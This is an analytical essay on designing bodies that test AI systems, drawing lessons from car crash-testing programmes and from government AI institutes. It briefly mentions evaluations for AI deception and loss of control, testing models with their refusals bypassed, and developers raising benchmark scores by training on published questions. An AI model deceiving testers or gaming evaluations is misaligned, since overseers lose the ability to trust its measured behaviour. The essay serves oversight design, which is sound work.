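# How to design a body that tests AI systems: government, private or hybrid, and what part the tested companies should play

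## What an AI benchmarking body is for and where the idea comes from

An AI benchmarking body is an organisation that designs tests for AI systems, runs them or has others run them, and reports the results to governments and the public. Some are government offices, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are private, such as the American nonprofit METR. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made an early and specific proposal for one in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (2023). His model was the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that crash-tests cars and is funded by insurers. Governments have since founded several testing bodies, but people who work on their design still disagree about who should own and pay for them and how involved the tested companies should be.

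### The information gap

The developer of an AI system knows what data it used to train the system, how much computing power the training took and how the system behaved in internal tests. A regulator, a hospital choosing a product or an ordinary user sees only the product and whatever the developer publishes. Frazier's example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released without useful information on its architecture, hardware, training data or training method.

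*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each discloses about how it builds, tests and distributes its main model. The average was about 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the researchers have since rewritten the indicators and added companies, so the low 2025 average is a firmer finding than the size of the drop. They also found that only some companies let outsiders examine a model before release, and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores.

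More openness would help, but it probably cannot close the gap alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives reasons to expect non-public information to become more important: developers may use some dangerous systems only inside the company, and they may publish less about their safeguards to keep criminals from breaking them. Withholding those details is reasonable, but it means someone needs to check the safeguards on the public's behalf. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside testers have had no access to developers' live internal systems, and METR piloted the first assessment with such access only in March 2026.

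The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which the technology changes quickly, evidence about its risks arrives slowly, and policymakers may have to decide before the evidence is clear. A testing body can shorten that delay for some kinds of evidence, but not all. Frazier took a list of what outsiders would need to track from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. It includes energy use, revenue, accident counts and the loss of skills among users, and test scores provide almost no information about these.

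### Benchmarks, evaluations and the people who run them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A simple one might consist of several hundred multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, scored by the share answered correctly. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, add that a community of researchers must have taken up the test as a shared way of comparing methods. They also interviewed 19 people who use benchmarks at work or have decided against them, and found that a low score could stop a model from being deployed but a high score did not guarantee it. Interviewees in product and policy jobs often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions because the tasks were too far from their own use.

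"Evaluation" is the wider word and covers any structured test of an AI system. In red-teaming, for instance, experts try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. In a human uplift study, researchers measure whether people do a task better with the AI than with, say, an internet search. Benchmarks are the cheap and repeatable end of this range. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly where time, expertise or money is short, and concedes that they cannot meet every objective. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency.)

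In a held-out test, the tester keeps the questions and answers from developers, because a system trained on the questions may score higher than it would on new ones. In its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, NIST takes models that developers volunteer and runs them on unseen data in a closed-off computing environment. The first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

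A third-party evaluator, such as METR, tests a developer's systems but is neither the developer nor its customer. Some third parties also perform audits, in which they examine a company's records, activities and claims to give assurance that the claims are true or that the company meets a standard. A benchmark score, by contrast, describes how a model performed on some tasks and does not show whether the company followed its own safety policy.

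### Frazier's proposal

Frazier published the proposal on 5 September 2023, when American legislators were already writing AI bills (Frazier counted 25 states where some had been introduced). Frazier argued that the country needed information before regulation, because rules made in ignorance might protect incumbents, discourage research on testing or drive companies abroad. An "AI Benchmarking Consortium" would supply that information by measuring what models can do and monitoring their effects on society.

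The precedent is car safety testing. Academic researchers began publishing studies of crash injuries before the government clearly understood how vehicle design hurt people. Automakers responded quickly without being ordered to, for example by fitting safer door latches. In 1959 insurers founded IIHS to apply the method on a larger scale. It would test specific safety features and show automakers the results, which would create pressure for better designs. Frazier drew three lessons from its record.

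The first concerned testing infrastructure. IIHS changed its frontal crash tests as automakers learned to do well on the old ones and added new features, and as unexpected problems appeared. It turned the results into ratings that car buyers could understand. An AI consortium would likewise have to keep its tests ahead of the technology or close behind it. Frazier thought the consortium could build on existing work such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark of progress toward human-level AI.

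Frazier turned next to expertise, arguing that testers need to know the technology at least as well as its builders do because they have to look for effects the builders did not intend. Developers can offer such people high salaries and the best equipment. The Federal Reserve attracts leading economists partly through prestige, but prestige takes years to build, and Frazier accepted that a new consortium might at first have to compete on pay.

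The last lesson was about public trust, which Frazier called a "social license". IIHS earned it through steady funding from insurers and a record of publicly contradicting the car industry. When automakers advertised their 1972 models as safer, IIHS ran the same tests on old and new cars and found that the new ones cost more to repair. Frazier suggested funding the consortium through AI insurers, if such a market formed, a trust that the largest developers would pay into, or a channel outside the yearly congressional budget.

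Frazier acknowledged that the analogy has limits. Car crashes are immediate, visible and well understood, whereas some harms from AI may build up over years and go unnoticed even by experts.

Frazier also argued that a consortium that only measures would be easier to launch than a regulator, because it would cost less and provoke fewer disputes about values. It would be less open, for example, to Senator Ted Cruz's objection that regulation would let China pull ahead. Frazier still described both staffing and funding as high hurdles. Events have partly supported the argument. By November 2024 there were enough government testing bodies to form an international network, which now has ten members. But a testing programme can be easy to launch and still leave the public no better informed. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported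 that when the White House announced in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date.

Frazier left open two questions that have since become central: what legal form the consortium should take and what part developers should play. It could be "a government entity, a private entity, or a hybrid", so long as it had the capacities described in the three lessons. Frazier notes that IIHS often works with automakers, regulators and other organisations that gather information, and concludes that an AI consortium "may benefit" from involving all of these groups directly in its daily work.

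That conclusion is stronger than the observation behind it justifies. A tester can work with a manufacturer by asking for technical data, sharing results and listening to complaints, while keeping the manufacturer out of choosing and scoring the tests. Taking part in daily operations would bring the manufacturer close to those decisions. The article gives no evidence that automakers have such a role at IIHS, and it attributes public trust in the Institute to independent funding and public disagreements with the industry, which suggests that they do not. Frazier wrote "may", and the passage reads as an invitation to discuss the idea, so it is weak support for giving developers an operating role.

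### The international consortium proposed a month later

In October 2023 Frazier co-wrote, with fourteen others, a parallel and more ambitious plan. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) started from problems of coordination among evaluators, developers and governments.

There were few third-party evaluators, and most had close ties to the companies whose systems they tested. Without a coordinator, several evaluators might study deception while nobody studied, say, the concentration of power. They had no common forum or reporting standards for sharing what they learned. There was also no agreed procedure for responding if one of them found a dangerous capability that other companies' models might have. Evaluators also seemed unlikely to keep up as more companies trained larger systems.

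Their most important worry for the design of a testing body was a race to the bottom. Suppose a government requires developers to get approval from an accredited evaluator before releasing a system, but lets them choose the evaluator. A lenient evaluator can then win customers by offering the same certificate for less work, and stricter evaluators must either relax their standards or lose business. To prevent this, they proposed that the consortium assign evaluators to the most advanced systems, certify evaluators for particular risks and set their prices.

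This paper is more careful than Frazier's article about developers' participation. It envisages developers as members but questions whether they should have the same privileges as independent evaluators. One option it describes is to give parties without a conflict of interest "active" membership, with a vote on decisions and standards, and the rest "passive" membership. One way the consortium might fail, according to the paper, is by turning into a lobby if developers or evaluators gain too much power in it.

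### The jobs of a benchmarking body

Whatever its legal form, a benchmarking body has six jobs, and developers could have a hand in any of them.

1. Choose what to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the ten-member network of government testing bodies, advises evaluators to settle the purpose first and then define precisely the ability they want to measure. "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague to test.
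2. Write the tests. This means tasks, a scoring rule and usually a plan for secrecy. The network warns that automatic grading pulls test writers toward whatever a machine can score easily, which may differ from what they set out to measure.
3. Obtain the models. Anyone can buy access to a public product, but only the developer can provide an unreleased one. In its long-running evaluation programmes NIST does not pick the systems at all, and tests only what their owners submit.
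4. Run the tests. Results depend heavily on how the tester prompts the model and sets it up. A poor set-up can hide abilities that the model has, so the network recommends identical scoring for all models but allows different prompts where the aim is to find out the most a model can do.
5. Report the results. Practice here is unsettled: *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes little consensus on how to disclose outside evaluations or act on them.
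6. Update the tests. Once the leading models all score near the top, a benchmark no longer separates them, and the body has to retire or replace it.

### Measuring, licensing and enforcing

None of the six jobs includes deciding whether a company may release a model. Measuring means finding out how a system performs, licensing means granting or refusing permission based on those findings, and enforcing means penalising those who break a rule. Much of the disagreement about benchmarking bodies arises because people have different powers in mind.

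American road safety keeps testing and regulation fairly separate. Studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that motorcycles with optional antilock brakes had a fatal crash rate 22 percent lower than identical models without them. The Institute could publish that figure, but it could not make the brakes compulsory. Harkey, testifying to Congress for the Institute, complained that it had repeatedly called on the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to require them. The weakness of a body that only measures is that it may be right for years and still depend on someone else to act.

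Several AI arrangements also stop short of licensing. The AI Security Institute, the UK's testing body, states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. In Illinois, a 2026 law known as SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, but they don't need the auditor's permission to release a model. The 2023 international plan went further, as its evaluators would have recommended approval or rejection of each system, and governments could have made evaluation a condition of release.

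The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. That body will invite the same confusion. People who don't want developers to judge whether their own products are safe enough to sell are objecting to a licensing power. Their objection has much less force against a developer's engineer who helps a tester get a model running. Similarly, someone can oppose a government veto over new models without opposing a government laboratory that publishes scores.

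The separation is never complete, though. Ratings affect sales even when no law refers to them, and Frazier wanted the consortium's results to shape regulation. As more comes to depend on a score, a developer gains more from influencing the test. Help from developers that does little harm in a research exercise could become unacceptable once a government uses the result to decide whether a model can be released.

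## How car crash-testing bodies are run and what automakers do in them

The US government's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and Euro NCAP each test new cars for crash safety and publish the results for buyers. American insurers fund IIHS, and Euro NCAP is a European association whose members include governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers. A company can still sell a car that gets a bad rating from any of the three. All of them deal regularly with automakers, and their rulebooks set out what automakers do in the testing and which parts they are kept out of. Frazier suggested that an AI testing body might benefit from involving the tested companies in its daily work, and the rulebooks are better evidence on that point than Frazier's article offered.

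### The US government's New Car Assessment Program

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set up the programme in 1978 and began crashing cars for it in 1979. Federal rules then required cars to pass a 30 mph crash into a barrier. According to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, a 2021 Motherboard magazine article, NHTSA's head, Joan Claybrook, avoided the slow process of changing that rule by ordering tests at 35 mph and publishing the results. Most cars failed. The Reagan administration then stopped the agency's guide to the results, so Jack Gillis, the employee responsible for it, quit and published it privately.

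NHTSA still controls most of the programme. It proposes new tests in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and decides on them after public comment. It chooses the models, buys the cars from dealers, hires laboratories to crash them and posts the results on its website. Cars earn up to five stars in crash tests, and driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking get a check mark if they pass. The programme runs on a small amount of federal money. Motherboard reported eight full-time staff and $8 million for 2020.

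Automakers give NHTSA much of the information it needs. In its 2021 model year *Request Letter* to the main automakers' association, NHTSA asked for each model's equipment and expected sales. Once it had selected a model, NHTSA told the manufacturer and wanted the technical details for setting up the test at least three weeks before the test.

Automakers also supply the results behind the check marks. A company reports that its braking system meets NHTSA's criteria and attaches supporting data, and NHTSA then recommends the system to buyers. The stars come from crashes that NHTSA commissioned, so they rest on much more independent evidence than the check marks buyers see on the same web page.

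NHTSA has extended self-reporting to its newest tests, which measure how badly a car would injure a pedestrian. Its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopted most of Euro NCAP's methods for these tests, though NHTSA's earlier proposal had listed self-reported data as a difference from the European programme. In the first results, released in September 2026, 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*. A car's page can show a pass, a fail, a pending rating or "not submitted". Buyers can't tell from "not submitted" whether the car would pass.

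### The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a private non-profit that writes its own test protocols, crashes cars at its own centre in Virginia and publishes ratings from "good" to "poor". According to its *About our tests*, IIHS buys the cars from dealers "just like an ordinary consumer". If an automaker wants a test outside the regular schedule, it reimburses IIHS for the car.

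The Institute also decides which version of a model to crash. Under IIHS's *Test Vehicle Selection* (2021), it usually picks a car with typical equipment in the most popular body style, which it identifies from counts of insurance policies. An automaker therefore can't choose an unusually well-equipped version for the test.

IIHS is less strict about who runs the test. Its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), a policy revised in August 2025, let a company crash its own car and receive an official rating if it submitted video, photographs, measurements of how far the structure had pushed into the cabin, and the dummy's sensor readings. The Institute kept this material confidential and destroyed it after settling the rating, retaining only summary figures. This protected commercial secrets, but nobody could go back to the full data if someone later doubted the rating.

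How much of this the Institute accepted depended on the company's record:

- For a redesign of a model that it had already rated, the Institute would take the manufacturer's results in most crash tests. It accepted results for automatic braking only if several of the company's models had already done well in such tests.
- For an entirely new model from a company with a record, it insisted on running one of the hardest tests itself, the driver-side small-overlap crash.
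- A company without a record could submit only passenger-side small-overlap results, and only after its car had earned a good rating in the Institute's own driver-side test.

The Institute did not accept manufacturers' results for headlights or for the updated moderate-overlap test, which adds a second dummy in the back seat.

Automakers see the tests well in advance. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* offers anyone the protocols, barrier drawings, rating calculators and email alerts about changes. IIHS published a draft of its new whiplash test, *Rear Impact 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025), in June 2025 and the first official version in December. The draft already included a procedure for companies to submit their own data.

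### Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP, a non-profit association, began publishing results in 1997. Automakers and their suppliers may not become members, but they may pay for tests. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, allows a member, an automaker or a third party to nominate a car, and whoever nominates it covers the cost. Each member sponsors at least one test a year, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*, and manufacturers often ask for ratings of their own models.

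The protocol limits a sponsor's influence over the test. Euro NCAP chooses which version of the car to test, using the same rules no matter who pays. It normally chooses the best-selling version with only standard safety equipment, so an automaker can't earn stars with an airbag that most buyers would have to order separately. The sponsor usually chooses the laboratory, but Euro NCAP makes the final decision. No brand may use the same laboratory more than three times in a row, presumably to keep a laboratory from becoming too dependent on one customer.

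Obtaining cars is harder in Europe than in America because automakers want a rating ready on the day a model goes on sale. If dealers already have the car, Euro NCAP generally buys it anonymously, according to DrivingElectric. Otherwise, it picks early cars at random from the production line or from a list the manufacturer provides. If inspectors find a prototype part in a test car, the manufacturer must either pay for a new test or have the finding made public. For the manufacturer's next two models, Euro NCAP also stops selecting cars from a list and waits until at least a month after customer deliveries begin.

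Automakers have to hand over technical data and, for some parts of the assessment, their own predicted results. If an automaker withholds the data, the car scores zero on that part when a member is paying for the test, and testing doesn't start when the automaker is paying.

Manufacturers can also learn of a bad Euro NCAP result before the public does. When a car performs unexpectedly badly, the manufacturer may ask to modify it and test again. It has to identify the cause, put the fix into production, update the cars it has already built and pay for the work. Euro NCAP then publishes only the new result. Buyers get a safer car, but they can't tell from the rating that the original design performed badly.

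The protocol contradicts itself on whether a sponsor can withdraw. It states that nobody can cancel a sponsorship agreement, but also that a sponsor may withdraw and pay the costs so far. An automaker that withdrew might only delay the rating, because a member can sponsor any model still unrated six months after the first cars are registered.

| | US NCAP | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Government programme | Private non-profit | Non-profit association |
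| Who pays | Taxpayers | Insurers | Whoever nominates the car, often its maker |
| Who sets the tests | NHTSA, after public comment | IIHS | Euro NCAP, in consultation with industry |
| Source of crash-test cars | Dealers | Dealers | Dealers, the production line or a maker's list |
| Who runs crash tests | Contract laboratories | IIHS, or the automaker with IIHS checking the data | Approved laboratories |
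| Who publishes | NHTSA | IIHS | Euro NCAP |

### How far automakers take part

Frazier was right that automakers help with everyday car testing, and they help more than the article showed. They supply data to all three organisations, comment on proposed tests, pay for many of Euro NCAP's assessments and run some of the Institute's tests themselves. An AI testing body that refused all such help would be stricter about company involvement than any of the three.

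Even so, none of the rulebooks gives an automaker a vote on which tests to adopt or lets it decide its own crash rating. Where a company has a larger role, the testers have usually added a safeguard, such as selecting cars at random or requiring a good record. The safeguards are weakest for NHTSA's check marks. NHTSA announced that it would run random checks on its side-airbag data, but how well this works depends on how many checks the agency can afford. "Daily operations" covers both kinds of work, and the car precedent supports including companies only in the supporting kind.

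Writing the tests is the most contested part. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told Motherboard that it is "almost impossible to build protocols from scratch" without knowing a new technology thoroughly, and that automakers and particularly their suppliers have that knowledge. Some safety advocates distrust working with the industry because it has a history of resisting safety measures. Both points seem correct to me. Euro NCAP responds by consulting companies widely but barring them from membership.

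In at least one case, industry associations helped write the test. In 2003 they and the Institute produced a joint procedure for judging whether side airbags could injure people sitting too close to them, and NHTSA later used its criteria. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the test because, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), the results were hard to reproduce and nobody had shown that they matched injuries in real crashes. The agency also believes that the test has served its purpose. This is poor evidence that the industry weakened the procedure, since a good test that led companies to fix their airbags might also leave few injuries to compare its results with.

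### Evidence that ratings change cars and save lives

The Institute has compared its ratings with road deaths. In 14 years of crash data, drivers of cars rated good in the original moderate-overlap test were 46 percent less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. In a decade of data on driver's-side crashes, drivers of cars rated good in the original side test were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor.

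The small-overlap test shows a smaller effect. *IIHS Small Overlap Front Crash Test Makes Impact* describes a study in which driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash were 12 percent lower for cars rated good than for cars rated poor. Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference* puts the reduction at 6 percent for crashes of all kinds. One would expect a smaller effect because the test imitates one type of frontal crash, while the study counted all types.

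These are comparisons of real crashes, and the Institute is assessing its own tests. Cars with good ratings may be newer or better equipped in other ways, and their owners may drive differently, so the results depend on how well the researchers allowed for these factors. Still, a 70 percent difference would be hard to explain by them alone.

The ratings may have led companies to build better cars. When the Institute began side testing in 2003, about one car in five earned a good rating, and now nearly all do. Some changes follow the tests closely. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the Institute's 2025 award covered only Hyundai Elantras built after October 2024, when Hyundai improved protection for rear passengers. Toyota's bZ4X qualified from December 2024, after Toyota changed the headlights on one version.

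NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) makes a similar case for check marks. About 6 percent of vehicles had a forward collision warning that met NHTSA's criteria in 2011, when the agency added the feature to the programme, and 92 percent did in 2023. The rise can't all be credited to the programme, because sensors were improving over the same years and the Institute was running its own tests of automatic braking from 2013.

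Euro NCAP estimates that it helped save more than 78,000 lives in its first 20 years. The estimate depends on a guess about how cars would have developed without the programme, so it is weaker evidence than the crash comparisons.

### Designing to the test

By 2012 nearly every new car did well in the existing frontal tests, yet frontal crashes still killed more than 10,000 people a year in the United States, as the Institute's president, Adrian Lund, told Work Truck. He also acknowledged in Automotive Fleet that most automakers designed their cars to do well in the tests that the Institute and NHTSA already ran.

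Those tests did not cover crashes in which only the outer edge of a car's front end hits a tree or another car. Most of the structures that crumple and absorb energy sit in the middle half of the car's width, so the force bypasses them and goes into the front wheel and the wall in front of the driver's feet. The small-overlap test reproduces this by driving a car at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that catches 25 percent of its width on the driver's side. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that new vehicles had "failed the test in droves".

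Automakers responded with stronger structures and better airbags, and most vehicles soon earned good ratings. The Institute then ran the same crash on the passenger side in research tests and found that the improvements did not always carry over, so a passenger in a highly rated car could have less protection than the driver.

The Institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, using a mirror image of the same crash and adding a dummy in the passenger seat. It also made its top award conditional on passenger-side protection, as Gardner Business Media's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test* reported. Since 2024 it has combined both sides in a single rating. Most vehicles now do well on both sides.

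The automakers had met the published standard and the driver's side really was stronger, so this was different from Volkswagen's cheating, in which it programmed cars to recognise an emissions test. But the rating had come to suggest more than the test measured. The Institute discovered this because it had the money and freedom to run crashes outside its protocol, and even so, the first passenger-side ratings came five years after the first driver-side ones.

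A test can also stop being useful without anyone exploiting a gap in it. The Institute dropped its old whiplash test in 2022 because almost all cars passed, although people in cars rated good were still getting neck injuries. Auto Dealer Today reports that only four of the first 18 small SUVs earned a good rating in the replacement, which simulates crashes at 30 mph as well as 20 mph.

### Why the US government programme fell behind

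NHTSA made its last major upgrade to the programme for the 2011 model year. Motherboard found that by the 2020 model year, 73 percent of the 353 cars NHTSA had tested received five stars, and all the others except the Ford Transit van received four. Claybrook, who had started the programme, argued that cars still differed in safety but that the standard was too low to show it.

Safety advocates and former officials mostly blame the way the government works. NHTSA first asked for comments on an overhaul in 2013 and published a plan in December 2015, which it meant to carry out in 2018. It received more than 300 comments, the administration changed, and the overhaul didn't happen. During roughly the same period, Euro NCAP introduced tests of automatic braking for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and then extended them to driving in the dark. Van Ratingen says Euro NCAP moved that fast largely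 because it is outside government. He has an interest in saying so, but the Institute's record of new tests is consistent with his view.

Automakers also complain that the programme is slow. John Bozzella, who heads their American trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wrote in *Vehicle safety is changing. NHTSA's NCAP should too* (2025) that NHTSA doesn't evaluate new technologies fast or often enough to help buyers. The Alliance wants a regular schedule of updates, more public education and closer collaboration. It also wants NHTSA to align the programme with its "regulatory and deregulatory priorities". Those priorities change with each administration, so this could make a regular schedule harder to keep.

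Earlier that year, in April 2025, the Alliance had asked NHTSA to wait at least one more year before adding pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance technologies, which were due for the 2026 model year. It pointed out that NHTSA had not yet published the pedestrian test procedures, and that companies had less than a year to redesign cars and buy test equipment. NHTSA accepted these reasons and postponed the changes to the 2027 model year. It disagreed that most cars should be able to pass a new test from the start, and it declined to wait for a more detailed rating system.

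Asking for the test procedures before testing begins is reasonable, so the delay is not clear proof that the industry controls the programme. But the Alliance had also argued that NHTSA would need to settle technical questions quickly to keep manufacturers in the programme. NHTSA has to take that argument seriously because it relies on companies' own results, whereas the Institute could buy the cars and test them without the manufacturers' participation.

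In August 2026 NHTSA proposed further delays of one year for a rating of crash-avoidance technology and two years for its updated overall ratings, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the proposal. The agency as a whole has also shrunk, from 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would create an office to run and expand the programme, according to congress.wiki's summary (2026). This might help with staffing, but the programme would stay inside the agency.

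### Where the analogy with AI fails

The Institute is independent partly because it can buy cars from dealers without asking the manufacturer. An AI testing body can't do that with an unreleased model, so Euro NCAP's dealings with early production cars are a closer parallel for pre-release testing. Euro NCAP needs many extra rules for these cars because it depends on the manufacturer to supply them.

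AI systems also change more often than cars do. A car's structure normally stays the same for several years, and the Institute carries a rating over from one model year to the next if the design hasn't changed significantly. An AI developer can alter a model or its safeguards at any time. Cars are starting to change more often through software, and Euro NCAP now publishes the software version of each car it tests, but a crash rating still depends largely on the car's structure and airbags.

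Publishing the test is also safer for cars than for AI systems. An automaker that studies the barrier's drawings still has to build a stronger car to pass, even if it strengthens only one side. But an AI developer can raise a score just by training the model on the published questions.

Crash testers can also check whether their tests work. Police record crashes and deaths, so researchers can compare the death rates of cars with good and poor ratings. Few AI harms have comparable data on how often people are exposed to them, and some of the most serious harms testers worry about have not happened. A body could therefore run an AI benchmark for years without learning whether systems with good scores cause less harm.

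Car insurers lose money when people crash, so they have a reason to pay for tests and want honest results. Their interests don't fully match the public's. Neck sprains are the injuries Americans report most often in car insurance claims, and the Institute has tested head restraints since 1995. NHTSA's pedestrian injury tests produced their first results only in 2026. AI insurers would probably also focus on harms that lead to claims, and might give little attention to damage that is spread thinly across society or too large for any insurer to cover.

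No group of AI insurers yet plays this role on a comparable scale. A few specialist companies have begun to insure against failures of AI products, while some general insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers would need a record of claims and clear rules on who is liable before they could tell which tests would save them money. AI insurers might later fund a testing body, as Frazier suggests, but a body that starts work now needs another source of income.

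## A government testing body

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are government offices that test AI models by agreement with the developers. The EU AI Office belongs to a regulator, so it can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

### The US centre

The Biden administration set up CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports on the order's effects at NASA.

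Its mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, covers unclassified tests for dangers to national security, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The centre also compares American systems with foreign ones and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is the industry's main contact in government and represents the United States against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, two jobs that fit less comfortably with testing. An office with those duties may prefer good results for American models even though it sells nothing.

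Developers give CAISI their models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry it out if someone bypasses the refusal. Specialists from other agencies take part through a group called TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

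*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the government has not disclosed the detailed terms. CAISI has also published far fewer reports than it has completed evaluations.

One report CAISI did publish, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at hacking. To compare models, CAISI combines many test results into a single score, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about ten in eleven if it scored 400 points higher. NIST also published the margins of error and described the method in appendices, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning.

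The centre does all this on $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that calls the centre "tiny". The government's crash-rating programme had a similar budget of $8 million in 2020.

### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money, according to the same report. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, took its present name in February 2025 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It studies subjects including hacking, biological and chemical misuse, and whether people could lose control of AI systems.

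Britain has no law requiring developers to hand over their models, so the institute depends on consent, as CAISI does. It publishes selected results and withholds what is commercially confidential or sensitive for national security. It has published a good deal on hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises one such report, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already done well in the institute's tests, so the institute concluded that the jump in hacking ability was not limited to one company's models, a conclusion that a developer testing only its own models could not have reached.

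### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises developers of general-purpose models under the 2024 AI Act. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers and policy specialists, so not all of them could test a model.

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model if it can't tell from the documents it has obtained whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

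Unlike CAISI and the UK institute, the Office therefore both tests and enforces. This gives developers more reason to cooperate with it, but also more reason to contest its methods and disclose only what the law requires. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, which limits what the public can learn from an evaluation. Enterprise DNA (2026), a data-skills company, noted that the enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. The four months since then are too short a time to judge their results.

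### How governments share the work

All three belong to the ten-member network whose testing guide was mentioned earlier. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

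The network's members divide joint exercises by subject and language. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. This lets a small institute contribute tests in its own languages without building everything else. The network issues guidance but doesn't approve models, and its members don't have to accept one another's results.

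In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes that year. The new name suggests agreement on how to measure, with less indication of what the measurements are for. This probably makes it easier for governments with different views on regulation to stay in, but it may also make it harder for the network to say that a result is bad enough to require action.

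### The United States in 2026

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several departments 60 days to build a testing scheme for advanced models. They were to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

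Developers could then voluntarily ask whether a model still in development was over the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, would get it early. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A draft from May allowed 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also left the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, out of the consultations.

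A week later, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI still published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, but that report was about a Chinese competitor, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

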